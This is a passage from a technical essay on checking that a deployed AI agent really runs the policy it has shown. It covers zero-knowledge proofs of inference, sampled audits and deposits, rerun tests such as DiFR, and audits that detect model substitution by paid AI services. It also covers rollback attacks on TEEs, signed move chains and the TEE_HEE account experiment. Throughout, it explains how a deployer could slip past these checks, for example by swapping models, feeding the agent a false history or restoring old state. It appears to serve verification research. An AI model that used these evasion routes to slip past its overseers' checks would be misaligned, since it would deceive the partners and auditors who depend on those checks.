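Tables also handle functions such as softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. NanoZK uses tables with 65,536 rows for this, and Wang found no measurable loss in the accuracy of three language models. Proving softmax can still be slow. In the related task of proving how a model was trained, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) found that softmax took 56–64% of the proving time.

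### What a proof costs

zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 803 seconds to prove a calculation by a model with 13 billion parameters. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite an estimate that a 2,000-token answer would therefore take about 18 days to prove, plus 23 days for commitments. That estimate looks much too high. It multiplies both times by the number of tokens, but according to Solberg, the 803 seconds covered 2,048 tokens and the system commits to the model only once, in 986 seconds.

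Newer systems are much faster. The table shows Solberg's results on one graphics processor (GPU) and Wang's on one ordinary processor. Wang's results are for single layers, not whole models, and leave out a one-time setup that took 17 minutes for the largest attention layer.

| System and network | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoZK, attention layer of width 16 | 0.9 s | 3–4 KB | 13 ms |
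| NanoZK, attention layer of width 256 | 184 s | 3–4 KB | 3.4 s |
| NanoZK, feed-forward layer | 6.3 s | 3–4 KB | 22 ms |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 135 MiB | 19 s |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B, 16,384 tokens | 397.5 s | 346 MiB | 40 s |

Wang timed proofs of complete transformer blocks (an attention layer plus a feed-forward layer) only up to a width of 128, where a proof took 94 seconds. GPT-2 Small has 12 blocks of width 768. Wang projects that proving all of them would take about two minutes on 12 GPUs and produce 83 KB of proofs, but hasn't tested this.

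Per parameter and token, Sable takes 40 to 64 times less time than zkLLM on Qwen2.5-32B, partly because it runs on a faster GPU. It also does less work because, unlike zkLLM, it doesn't hide the weights. Solberg describes FlashProve, a zero-knowledge system that does hide the weights. Anthropic developed it in 2026 and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses about 16 billion for each token. FlashProve proved a batch of 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens in 223 seconds, about 54 times faster than zkLLM per active parameter and token. Each proof is about 18.8 MB.

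Estimates of the overhead, relative to running the model, differ widely. In 2023, Sun and colleagues put it at 10 to 20 times for a model the size of GPT-2, while Anchuri and colleagues say it is typically 1,000 times or more. For Qwen2.5-32B, Solberg measured an overhead of 41 to 50 times compared with running the same integer model, and about 90 times compared with a faster, conventional system.

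### Which agents can prove every move

An agent built on Qwen2.5-32B with a 4,096-token history would need about a minute and a half to prove a move, and Solberg estimates that each proof would cost 6.4 cents. That is acceptable for a supply contract with one decision a day, but too slow for an agent that trades every second. The partner would also have to download 135 MiB for each move.

The deployer could save time by proving a whole game at once, though Sable would need a small change to allow the partner's moves between the agent's. If 100 rounds fit into 16,384 tokens, one proof would take about 4 seconds and cost 0.28 cents per round. But the partner would discover a substitution only at the end, so the deposit would have to cover everything the deployer could gain by cheating in all 100 rounds.

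By default, FlashProve proves a single token, the model's top-scoring choice. This suits an agent that answers "cooperate" or "defect" in one token, but not an agent that reasons at length first. FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling, so it can't verify a policy that forgives at random.

Without a GPU, even old language models are slow to prove. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured proving times of 104 seconds for GPT-2 Small and 526 seconds for GPT-2 Large on 32 processor threads, with only 16 tokens of context. Sixteen tokens can hold eight rounds if each move takes one token. Increasing the context from 4 to 32 tokens multiplied the proving time by about 1.8.

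The networks in social-dilemma research are far smaller. The one that Weis and colleagues trained has 49,152 weights in its inner loop, while Qwen2.5-32B has about 660,000 times as many parameters. A feed-forward layer of width 64 usually has about 33,000 weights, and NanoZK proves one in 6.3 seconds on an ordinary processor. A few seconds per move is therefore a reasonable guess for the recurrent network, though Wang tested only transformers. NanoZK's circuit has a fixed size, and small layers leave much of it unused, so a purpose-built circuit could be faster.

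With a recurrent network, the deployer can also commit to the network's running summary after each round and prove only that the new summary and move follow from the previous summary and the latest moves. The computation needed to prove each move then stays the same however long the game lasts, whereas with a transformer the history to be proved keeps growing.

Proving every move is therefore practical for small networks that have at least a few seconds between moves, and for large language models that make infrequent, valuable decisions. For faster agents, the partner has to accept delayed proofs or checks that need less computation but give weaker guarantees.

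### Policies that use chance

When agents occasionally make mistakes, two tit-for-tat players can get stuck retaliating against each other. Generous tit-for-tat avoids this by sometimes cooperating after the partner has defected, say one time in three. With the payoffs used here, it can't forgive more often without rewarding defection. A partner that defects once gains 2 points, and in the next round has a 2/3 chance of losing 3, so on average it breaks even.

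Suppose the deployer shows this policy but runs one that never forgives. A single refusal to forgive isn't evidence of cheating, because the policy shown also refuses two times out of three. Even eight refusals in a row would happen about 4% of the time under the policy shown.

A proof that the move came from the right weights isn't enough if either side controls the random seed. The deployer could keep drawing seeds until the policy defects. Sable derives its seed from a number supplied by the client, which is fine for a chatbot, but in a game, a partner that knows the policy could pick seeds that make it forgive every time.

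The remedy is again to combine a secret number s, which the deployer commits to at the start of the game, with a fresh random number v, which the partner sends before round t. The agent calculates

u = H(s ‖ v ‖ t) / 2²⁵⁶,

where H is SHA-256 read as a whole number, so u lies between 0 and 1. If the partner defected in the previous round, the agent forgives when u is below 1/3. (A verifiable random function does a similar job, using a secret key to produce a random-looking number and a proof that the number is correct.)

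The proof now has to show that s matches its commitment and that the move follows from u. If u is 0.21, the agent must cooperate, and the deployer can't produce a valid proof for defecting. A single move can therefore expose the cheat. The deployer must also forfeit its deposit if it doesn't provide a proof, because otherwise it could withdraw whenever it disliked the result.

Zero knowledge matters even if the policy is public, because s must stay secret until the game ends. A partner who knew s could choose each v so that the agent forgives, defect in every round and get 5 points each time, while the agent gets 0.

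When Solberg switched Sable from always picking the top-scoring token to sampling at random, the proof grew by only 0.08 MiB and the proving time hardly changed. A shared seed greatly restricts a language model's output even without a cryptographic proof. Karvonen and colleagues found that when the verifier reran the model with the same seed, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The rest differed because of small rounding differences between machines, which a model that uses exact integer arithmetic avoids.

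### Proving a property of a hidden rule

So far the partner has known the policy, or trusted an auditor who does. A deployer may instead want to keep its rule secret from everyone and prove only that the rule never defects first. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023) provide a theoretical model for this in *Zero-Knowledge Mechanisms*, though their main subject is sellers and auctioneers who want to commit to rules without revealing them. The traditional solution is to give the rules to a trusted go-between, but the go-between can leak them. They describe how Goethe gave his lawyer a secret minimum price for a manuscript, and the lawyer leaked it to the publisher, who could then bid exactly that amount.

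Canetti and colleagues replace the go-between with cryptography and describe how a player could use the same method in a game with several moves. The player commits to a hidden strategy at the start and proves, in zero knowledge, that the strategy has certain properties. With each move, the player proves that the move is consistent with the committed strategy. The method exposes a player who breaks the commitment but doesn't stop them, so Canetti and colleagues assume that exposure has severe consequences.

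Proving that a move came from a simple rule takes very little cryptography. A rule that remembers one round and doesn't use chance consists of five choices: the opening move and a reply to each of the four possible outcomes. In Canetti and colleagues' scheme, everyone knows two numbers, g and h, and a large prime. To commit to a choice, the deployer raises g (for "defect") or h (for "cooperate") to a secret power, divides by the prime and publishes the remainder. With g = 2, h = 3 and the prime 23, both 2⁷ and 3⁵ leave a remainder of 13, so the partner can't tell which choice 13 represents. With numbers this small, the deployer could find both exponents and later claim either choice, but with a suitable large prime, nobody knows a practical way to do that. Canetti and colleagues say their examples need so little computation that they could run on a smartwatch.

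To prove that this rule never defects first, the deployer opens two of the five commitments: the opening move and the reply to mutual cooperation. If both are "cooperate", the rule can't defect until the partner has. The other three choices stay secret until the game reaches them. The deployer needs a zero-knowledge proof to reveal less than a whole choice, for example that the rule forgives at least a quarter of the time, without giving the exact rate. Canetti and colleagues show how a player can prove that it drew an outcome fairly while keeping the odds secret.

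### Why all histories are harder than one move

Proving that a policy has a property may involve every history that could arise, while proving a single move involves only one. If the policy is deterministic, the partner's past moves determine the whole history, so there are 2⁹⁹ possible histories before the last round of a 100-round game, too many for any deployer to prove case by case.

"Never defects first" is one of the easier properties to prove. If the policy is deterministic and neither side has defected yet, there is only one possible history of each length, in which both sides have always cooperated. For a 100-round game, the deployer can run the network against a partner that always cooperates and prove that the network cooperates in all 100 rounds. The proof can also cover games of any length, because a network rounded to integers has a finite number of internal states and must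 eventually repeat one. If it has cooperated up to that point and doesn't use the round number, it will keep cooperating as long as the partner does.

A promise about how the agent treats a partner who has sometimes defected covers far more histories, so the deployer needs an argument that handles many at once. In the small network, where a is the agent's count of cooperative moves and b is the partner's, the difference between the agent's two totals is (a + 5b) − (3a − 4b) = 9b − 2a. If b is at least 2, this difference is at least 9 × 2 − 2 × 5 = 8, and the unit in favour is positive, so the agent cooperates. This inequality covers 832 of the 1,024 possible five-round histories. The deployer could prove in zero knowledge that its hidden weights satisfy it.

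Such arguments are harder to find for large networks. Each layer's bounds are computed from the previous layer's, and they usually get looser with each layer until they no longer show which move the network will choose. The deployer may then be unable to prove a true property.

Canetti and colleagues require only that a property have a proof of reasonable size. They consider this a minor restriction, because a designer who knows that a rule has some property must have been convinced of it somehow. That argument is reasonable for a designed auction, but less so for a trained network. The network's developer may believe that it reciprocates because it did so in thousands of tests, which is good evidence but not a proof that it reciprocates after every possible history.

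A deployer that wants to make a general promise can instead build it into the policy. The deployer commits to a program that includes a wrapper like the one suggested for attestation, which allows a defection only after the partner has defected. The promise then follows from a few lines of code, whatever the network does, and the deployer has to prove only that each move came from the complete program.

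## Checking a sample of moves

If proving every move takes too much computation, the partner can check a few moves afterward. During play, the deployer records each move with the history and random numbers used to choose it, and sends the partner a digest of each record. Later the partner picks some records at random and the deployer reveals them. Someone with a copy of the policy then reruns it on the recorded inputs and checks whether it produces the same moves. If the weights are secret, an auditor has to do the rerun.

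The deployer must commit to its records before it learns which moves the partner will check. Otherwise it could run the shown policy on those moves and another policy on the rest. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft about agreements between rival states, also proposes recording everything before checking a random sample.

### What a 5% audit deters

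Suppose the partner checks 5% of moves and the checks make no mistakes. If the deployer substitutes one move, the partner catches it 5% of the time. If the deployer substitutes twenty, the partner misses all of them with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so it catches at least one about 64% of the time.

A check before play deters substitution if it catches half of all cases, but an audit happens after the partner has cooperated, so it needs a penalty. The deployer gains 2 points by defecting against a cooperator. Since the partner has a 5% chance of catching a defection, the deployer must forfeit at least 40 points when caught for the penalty to deter a single defection.

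The timing of the audit also matters. Suppose the partner doesn't notice the defections, perhaps because they consist of slightly worse data. If the partner audits during the game and stops at the first failure, a deposit of 40 deters any number of defections, since each carries its own 5% risk of losing the deposit. If it audits only at the end, the deployer gains 40 points from twenty defections and loses an average of 0.64 × 40, or about 26, so it benefits from cheating. The deposit would have to be at least 62.4 to deter twenty defections and about 201 to deter a hundred, slightly more than the deployer's entire gain from them.

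### Why honest re-runs disagree

Tit-for-tat gives the same move whenever anyone runs it on the same history. A large network may not, because computers round after each addition, which makes the total depend on the order of the additions. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. On a GPU, the order depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests the GPU is handling.

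Karvonen and colleagues cite a study that sent one input to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters 1,000 times. The model always picked its top-scoring token, yet it produced 80 different outputs. Software that fixes the order of additions can prevent this on identical machines, but the deployer and the partner may use different machines.

To tell rounding from cheating, DiFR, the method that Karvonen and colleagues published in November 2025, measures the size of each mismatch.

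The deployer and the partner first agree on a random seed. The network gives each possible token a score. The sampler adds noise generated from the seed and scaled by the temperature, then picks the token with the highest total. The partner runs the recorded text through its own copy of the network, adds the same noise, and calculates how far the deployer's token falls short of the highest total.

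Suppose cooperating scores 2 and defecting scores 0, and the seed adds 0.3 to cooperating and 1.1 to defecting. The totals are 2.3 and 1.1, so the agent should cooperate. If it defects, the move it chose scores 1.2 less than the move it should have made. If the totals were 2.300 and 2.299 instead, rounding could easily explain the defection.

A gap of 1.2 is more suspicious for some networks than for others. With Llama 3.1 8B, only about one honest token in a thousand had a gap above 0.15 in any of the five setups the researchers tried. Qwen3-30B-A3B is noisier because it sends each token through only some of its parts, and small rounding differences can change which ones. In one honest setup with a different type of GPU, one Qwen token in a thousand had a gap above 4.

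To detect subtler changes, DiFR averages the gaps over many tokens. The table shows how well this average separated altered versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B from honest ones. The scores count only alarm thresholds that flag at most 1% of honest batches. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Change | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different random seed | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
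| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 0.792 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stored attention values rounded to 8 bits | 0.537 | 0.718 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.499 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

The temperature change went undetected because the researchers had to allow for differences between several honest setups. When both sides used the same hardware and software, the researchers could detect it from a few thousand tokens. In the earlier example of an agent that defects 12% of the time after mutual cooperation, the temperature change would raise that rate to 14%.

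Ten thousand tokens could cover 10,000 moves by an agent that answers in one token, or 20 moves by one that reasons for 500 tokens before each move. If a batch's average fails the check, the partner can tell that something in the batch was wrong, but not which move. However, a defection with a very large gap can stand out by itself, which is useful to a partner worried about a single betrayal.

The deployer can speed up detection by sending compressed copies of the network's internal values. With these copies, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights almost perfectly. But the values show only that the network processed the text, not that it chose the text. A deployer could write "defect" itself, run the network over it and send genuine values.

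### Opening part of a computation

A partner needs a full copy of the network to re-run a move. In March 2026, Anchuri and colleagues published a method for a partner that holds only a commitment to the weights. For each move, the deployer also commits to every intermediate value in the calculation. The partner then picks a random path through the network, and the deployer opens the values and weights needed to check it.

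In the small network from the zero-knowledge example, the unit in favour of cooperating had a value of 23 and the unit against had a value of 0, so the agent should cooperate. To defect, the deployer could claim that the unit against has a value of 30. If the partner checks that unit, it gets 0 and catches the lie. If it checks the other unit, it finds nothing wrong. One check therefore catches this lie half the time.

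In a deeper network, the partner starts at a random output unit and checks its value against all the units that feed into it. The partner then picks one of those units at random and repeats the check until it reaches the input. Checking isolated units works less well, because networks that behave differently can have nearly identical early layers.

For Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, committing to the intermediate values took 5.8 milliseconds. The proof was about 3.4 MB and took 12.44 milliseconds to check. On the same machine, the older zero-knowledge system zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof and 2.36 seconds to check it, although its proofs are smaller, at 183 kB. The faster method also reveals the weights that the partner checks.

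Its guarantee is much weaker. Anchuri and colleagues' evidence mainly covers the case where a deployer runs a different model and commits to that model's real intermediate values. They compared the chat and base versions of Llama-2-7B on 25 texts and found measurable differences in every block of layers. They also tried to forge values that would pass, but none of about 3.5 million paths came close.

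A deployer may not need another model to cheat on a reciprocity policy, because it can run the right network and alter one result when defecting would benefit it. Anchuri and colleagues leave protection against arbitrary cheating by language models as an open problem. If the deployer alters one unit in a layer of N units, checking a single path finds the change with probability at most 1/N. In a layer of 4,096 units, the partner would need to check about 2,800 independent paths for an even chance of finding it.

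They say their guarantee extends to networks with only two possible answers, since a cheat can only flip the answer. That would cover "cooperate" and "defect", but the claim is hard to reconcile with the 1/N limit, because altering one unit may be enough to flip a close decision.

### Audits of commercial model services

Customers who pay for access to a named language model have a problem similar to the partner's, since they usually see only the text they get back. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treated this as a statistical question of whether the service's answers and a trusted copy's could have come from the same distribution. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) reduced requests to the service to one per prompt. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examined how a dishonest provider could evade such tests, for example by mixing in answers from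 the real model or recognising test questions.

A tested model can also differ from the released one. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked near the top of LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote between anonymous answers. Meta's announcement mentioned that the ranked version was an experimental one tuned for conversation, but people could not download that version. The downloadable version ranked far lower when LMArena tested it.

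*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited three resellers that claimed to offer official models. Of 24 combinations of reseller and model, 11 failed a fingerprint test, which identifies a model from its answers to chosen questions. In trials on models the researchers controlled, the test wrongly flagged honest models 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions. At a 3% false-alarm rate, 24 honest services would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so errors are unlikely to explain most of the failures. But one service sold as GPT-5-mini matched the larger GPT-5, which a reseller trying to save money would have little reason to supply.

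Passing the test also proved little. Gemini-2.5-flash matched its fingerprint at all three resellers, but its accuracy there on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% through Google's own service. The researchers could not establish why.

A deployer that cheats only occasionally resembles a service that replaces some of its answers. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) designed a test for such substitution in *API-TAIL*. The test measures how surprising each answer is for the claimed model, fits one temperature to the whole batch, and counts the answers that still look unusual. It raises an alarm if that count exceeds the number honest copies produce under a range of settings. The table shows how often 200 requests exposed substitution in simulated audits with short answers.

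| Claimed model and substitute | 5% replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, replaced by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B, replaced by Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 29% | 89% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, replaced by its previous release from an outside provider | 9% | 33% | 73% |

Across 26 services that the researchers classed as honest, API-TAIL's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. Once the two older tests had to tolerate the same range of honest settings, they caught none of the 10% substitutions they were tried on. But with long answers from the previous Qwen release on its developer's own platform, API-TAIL caught at most 7% of cases, even when a quarter of the answers came from the substitute.

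Whether a setting counts as honest depends on what the customer wants. API-TAIL is designed to cancel out changes in temperature. A chatbot user may not mind those changes, but they affect how often a reciprocity agent defects. API-TAIL also flagged, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, a service that added its own system prompt. For a partner, that alarm would be correct, since the prompt is part of the policy.

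Other papers from 2026 also report strong results. *KBF* (2026) detected all 155 substitutions tested and rejected none of the 16 honest controls. In simulations, it caught 95% of cases where the substitute gave 15% of the answers. The test in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) needs 250 requests per audit and can reject the correct model if its settings have changed.

*AgentProv* (2026) compares an agent's choices of tools instead of its wording and detected substitution in all 630 pairs of models tested. This method is closer to what a reciprocity partner needs, because the partner could present made-up histories to the agent and compare its moves. However, the deployer might recognise those histories as a test, so auditing real moves is safer.

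Moves alone carry much less information than text. Suppose the shown policy defects 12% of the time after mutual cooperation and the running policy 20%. Without the random seed, the partner would need about 120 such rounds to detect the difference about three times in four, with a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

### When one move matters most

Sampling works best when a deployer has to cheat often to gain much. Sun and colleagues argue that monitoring and penalties are inadequate when payoffs have fat tails, meaning a few rare outcomes account for much of the total. They cite incidents in which people exploited unequal payoffs in commitments, causing a $20 million loss.

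Suppose defecting would gain 2 points on 99 of 100 moves and 2,000 points on the other. With 5% audits and a deposit of 40, the deployer can play honestly 99 times, defect once, and come out 1,998 points ahead on average. Deterring that defection would take a deposit of 40,000.

If the partner knows which move is valuable, it can be certain to check that move, and a deposit of 2,000 is enough. More generally, if defecting gains G and the deposit is D, the partner has to check with probability at least G/D. If G is larger than D, even checking every move is not enough. If the partner learns only afterward how much a move was worth, it has to set a deposit large enough for the most valuable move that could arise.

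A deposit large enough to deter the deployer may still be too small to compensate the partner. The partner loses 3 points from each defection, but a 5% chance of receiving a 40-point deposit returns only 2 points on average. Full compensation would require a deposit of 60 points. Money can't undo some losses, such as the disclosure of a secret, so in those cases the partner needs proof before the move takes effect.

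### Who holds the deposit

The deployer and its partner need a third party to hold the deployer's deposit and settle disputes. A deployer holding its own deposit could refuse to pay, and a partner holding it could invent a failed check to claim the money.

Anchuri and colleagues describe a way to settle disputes with little computation when two parties run the same network and at least one is honest. If their answers differ, the parties compare intermediate results, halving the search each time, until they find the first step where they disagree. A judge then needs to recompute only that step. For a calculation with 192 recorded steps, the search takes about eight comparisons. Both machines have to round in the same way, or two honest parties could disagree.

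A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, can hold the deposit and pay it out by fixed rules. But Sun and colleagues point out that whoever decides the order of transactions can see others' transactions and insert their own for profit. The partner also has to trust whoever decides the order not to delay its complaint until the deployer has withdrawn the deposit.

The rules for forfeiting a deposit must allow for false alarms. If the partner checks 5% of 1,000 moves and each check wrongly fails 1% of the time, an honest deployer has about a 40% chance of at least one failure. *A system overview* warns that an agreement can collapse if every technical fault counts as a violation, but that cheats will blame malfunctions if faults are easily excused. It recommends agreeing beforehand on a procedure for investigating failures, with the deployer disclosing more at each stage. Forgiving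 the first failure would reduce the honest deployer's risk to about 9%, but a cheat could then defect once without penalty and save that defection for the most valuable move.

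## True inputs, intact memory and control of the action

Proofs, attestation reports and audits can all confirm that the shown policy chose a move. But a deployer can still make that policy defect by giving it a false record of the game.

Suppose both sides play tit-for-tat for ten rounds, and the deployer runs exactly the policy it showed. Both cooperate for nine rounds. Before the tenth, the deployer's machine gives the agent a false record in which the partner defected in round nine, so the agent defects, as tit-for-tat requires. The deployer finishes with 32 points and the partner with 27, the same totals as when the deployer substituted a policy that betrays in the last round. The proof of inference is still valid, because it doesn't check whether the history is true. An auditor who reruns the move on the recorded inputs also gets "defect".

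If the partner can see which history the proof refers to, it can compare that history with its own memory of the game and reject the proof if the two differ. But whoever decides whether the deployer forfeits its deposit can't tell from the two conflicting accounts which history is true.

### Signing and chaining the moves

The two sides can settle the matter in advance by signing their moves.

1. Before the first round, each side creates a key pair and sends the other its public key, and they agree on a new game number. The partner checks that its own public key is part of the attested or committed policy. Otherwise, the deployer could insert a different key and sign false moves in the partner's name.
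2. In each round, each side signs a message containing the game number, the round number, the latest link of the chain and its move. If they move at the same time, they first exchange cryptographic commitments to their moves, so that neither can wait to see what the other does.
3. Both sides hash the latest link together with the two signed messages. The result is the new link.
4. Before choosing its next move, the policy checks the partner's signature, the numbers and the link. If anything is wrong, it makes no move.
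5. The proof or attestation covers these checks as well as the choice of move, so the deployer can't skip them.

The toy hash from earlier shows how each link depends on all the moves so far. Let the first link be the game number, 7, and write 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection, leaving out the signatures. The link is 777 after one round of mutual cooperation, 973 after two and 896 after three. Changing the partner's second move to a defection changes the last two links to 972 and 932. With a real hash function, one 32-byte link therefore fixes the whole history, and two parties can check that they agree on it by comparing that link.

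Signatures protect both sides. A partner that defected can't later claim to have cooperated, because the deployer has its signed defection.

The deployer can still withhold messages because it controls the agent's network connection. If the policy treats a missing message as defection, the deployer can make the agent retaliate by disconnecting it. Stopping when a message is missing is safer, but it lets either side end the game at any time, which matters most when one side has already delivered and the other has not.

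### Moves that happen in the physical world

A signature proves what a party said it did, but the statement can still be false. A supplier can load 80 crates and sign a statement that it shipped 100, and the chain will preserve that statement unchanged.

A person or device has to observe physical moves. Forough and colleagues distinguish a message's provenance (where it came from and which attested components influenced it) from its freshness (whether it is new rather than a replay). A sensor with its own signing key can help with both. But if the policy depends on the temperature of a delivery and the deployer controls the thermometer, the deployer can hold a lamp next to the thermometer, which will then sign a reading that is genuine and fresh but misleading. Agents that look up information through outside services have the same problem.

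It helps to give the sensor to someone who gains nothing from the result, or to use several sensors with different owners. A receipt signed by the recipient is good evidence of delivery, but a recipient who wants a refund can refuse to sign.

Accidental misreadings also do damage, since just one can set off the retaliation that generous tit-for-tat is designed to avoid. Suppose two ordinary tit-for-tat players each misread one move in a hundred, whether it was cooperation or defection. By round 51, each cooperates with a probability of about 68%. In the long run, each of the four outcomes occurs a quarter of the time, and the players average 2.25 points per round instead of 3. Accidental errors also help a deployer hide a deliberate false reading, because it looks the same as an accidental one.

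### Restarting a policy from an earlier state

Correct inputs don't help if the policy loses its memory of them. A program in a TEE loses its working memory when it stops, so it has to keep its state on the deployer's disk. It first encrypts (seals) the state so that the deployer can't read or change it. But the deployer can keep an old copy and supply it after a restart, which is called a rollback attack.

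*The Forking Way* (2024) describes the attack for a program that moves from state s to state f(s, i) when it receives input i. One example is a policy that returns favours and whose state records how many it owes.

- In state s₀ the policy owes nothing. The partner does it a favour, i₁, so it moves to s₁ = f(s₀, i₁), in which it owes one, and seals that state.
- The deployer stops the program, restarts it and supplies s₀ instead of s₁.
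- The partner asks for a favour in return, i₂. From s₁ the policy would have agreed. It moves instead to f(s₀, i₂) and refuses, because its records show no debt.

A deployer can restore an agent's old saved state even when the program, the attestation report and any proof that the policy refused are all genuine. Signing the moves does not prevent this attack by itself, since the first half of a signed history is still validly signed. Tit-for-tat is vulnerable too. If the partner defected by accident in round three, the deployer can save the state from that moment and restore it in round ten to make the agent retaliate a second time.

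The usual defence against restoring a program from an old saved state is a counter that can only go up. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (Brandenburger, Lorenz and colleagues, 2017) describes how this works. The program advances the counter whenever it saves its state and stores the new value with the state. After a restart, it compares the stored value with the counter. If the state is old, the stored value is lower.

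They also list the counter's drawbacks. If the machine crashes after the counter advances but before the new value is saved with the state, an honest deployer looks like a cheat. By Bagwell's argument, such false alarms give a partner reason to ignore alarms. The counter also belongs to one machine, so the deployer can't move the agent elsewhere without help from a trusted party.

*On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) notes that commercial TEEs rarely offer such a counter, and adds a software version to processors based on the open RISC-V design. Outside services can do the same job. *CVM-Store* (2026) reports that they add 1 to 76 milliseconds each time the state advances, which is a burden for a busy database but trivial for an agent that moves once a second. Synchronising less often saves time but lets an attacker undo more.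 Even synchronising after every write leaves one write exposed, which could be the record of a large favour. The agent should therefore finish saving the record of a favour before it acknowledges receiving the favour.

Some agent platforms already include this protection. Omega, a platform by Bodea and colleagues, keeps each application's long-term memory in an encrypted log and numbers the entries with a trusted counter, because changing an agent's record of its past decisions can change its future ones.

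### Letting the partner remember

In a game between two parties, the partner can replace the counter, because it already sends the latest link of the chain with each move. An agent restarted from an old state will have an older link, find that the two don't match and stop. The partner has to store only 32 bytes for this check.

This approach also allows recovery from genuine crashes. Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025) point out in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* that systems that treat every rollback as an attack also block legitimate recovery from corrupted data or a bad configuration. Their system permits rollbacks that a written policy authorises and records them in a tamper-evident log. A reciprocity agent could restore a backup from two rounds ago and ask its partner for the missing signed rounds, so the partner should keep recent messages as well as the latest link.

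An agent with many partners is harder to protect. If it bases its moves on how all of them have treated it, the deployer can show one partner a history that leaves out what another did. Brandenburger and colleagues' protocol links all the clients' operations in one chain, while each client stores only a small, fixed amount of data. Once the server has given two clients different histories, it can never show either client the other's later operations without exposing the inconsistency. Their prototype ran at 72–98% of the speed of the same TEE-protected database without the protocol. However, they assume that the clients trust each other, and an agent's partners may be competitors with reasons to lie about what they saw.

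### Proving that nothing else acts

Even if the history is true, the memory is intact and the policy outputs "cooperate", another program on the deployer's machine may still send "defect". Clifton's robots have this problem with their buttons, and he suggests physical zero-knowledge proofs as a possible remedy in his agenda for the Effective Altruism Foundation.

Attestation gives evidence that a certain program is running, but the partner also needs evidence that no other program can make the move, which is much harder to get. One idea is to leave the deployer no spare computing power. If the deployer's machine can perform A operations a second and the policy needs B, the partner sets puzzles that use up the remaining A − B. But the deployer has an incentive to understate A, and a secret shortcut for solving the puzzles would free some capacity. The approach won't work for reciprocity anyway,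 because a program that sends the word "defect" needs almost no computing power.

It is easier to make other programs' messages worthless, which the signing key that guards against a decoy TEE can also do. If the attested program never exports the key and signs only the policy's output, the deployer can still run other programs, but none of them can sign a move.

### An agent with its own social-media account

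Passwords are harder to lock away than keys, because a person has usually seen them and websites offer ways to reset them. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* explains how developers from Teleport, Flashbots and Nous Research tried in 2024 to give a language-model agent called TEE_HEE sole control of an X account.

The developers gave the program in the TEE the password to an email account. The program checked that the account had no recovery options and changed the password to one it had generated. It then logged in to X, changed the password there too, linked the X account to the email address it controlled, and removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions. Immediately after the reset, it produced an attestation report containing the account's name. Anyone could compare the report with the published source code to confirm that the program had taken over the account.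 The virtual machine had no remote login, and the agent posted every 30 minutes. The agent also had an Ethereum wallet, which was simpler to set up because the program could create the key itself.

The developers acknowledged that the control had limits. After seven days, the program printed the credentials to a log so that a person could recover the account. The original attestation report would still look valid on the eighth day, so an observer had to read the code to know when the guarantee ended. The language model ran on an outside service, OpenRouter, which the developers trusted to run the model they had requested. They could also stop the agent by switching off the machine.

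X was also outside the TEE. A company that runs a platform can normally suspend an account or delete its posts, no matter who holds the password. TEE_HEE's developers could show that they weren't writing the posts, but they couldn't control what X did with those posts.

The demonstration shows that a deployer can give up control of an account and provide evidence that it did. It doesn't test whether a partner with money at stake would have been safe. The TEE's known weaknesses against an owner with physical access still apply, and a deployer that extracts the signing key can make any move it likes.

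### Keys that other people can use

The same hardware can also hide who controls a key. Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2024), in *Liquefaction*, built a wallet that keeps a private key in a TEE and attaches rules to its use. The owner can rent the key out, share it or pool it with others without leaving a direct trace on the blockchain. *DAO Decentralization* (2023) describes a wallet of this kind for buying votes in DAOs, organisations whose members vote through a blockchain.

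This matters to a partner who trusts a key because of its record. A key that has signed 200 cooperative moves may belong to a reliable agent, or someone may have rented it that morning to sign the next move.

Cryptographers have proposed a test for such arrangements, called a proof of complete knowledge. An ordinary proof of knowledge shows that the prover can use a secret, but the secret may be split among several parties or locked in a TEE that restricts its use (D'Antona, Hoffmann and Pietrzak, 2026, *SPoCK*). To prove complete knowledge, the prover has to evaluate a hash function on a huge number of inputs. The test assumes that a TEE or a group working jointly could handle only a fraction of these inputs under restrictions. The prover must therefore know the rest openly, and they are enough to reconstruct the secret. Earlier versions needed so many hashes that their designers suggested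 using old Bitcoin-mining machines. *SPoCK* requires the prover to compute the hashes one after another, so far fewer are needed and honest users could use standard hardware. A variant that needs a lot of memory gives better protection against TEEs.

A proof that someone can know a key in full suits a voter who wants to show that they haven't sold their vote. A reciprocity agent should fail it, because anyone who knows the agent's full key can sign a defection with it. The agent's partner wants a key that only the policy can use, so the partner should ask for the attestation report on the program that created the key and check the code for any rule that lets someone else sign.

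Chaining moves provides some protection against key rental. Someone who rents a key for an hour could sign messages to use later, but every valid move has to include the latest link in the chain. The link for a future round depends on signatures the partner hasn't made yet, so the renter can't prepare a move for that round.

### Contracts that make the move themselves

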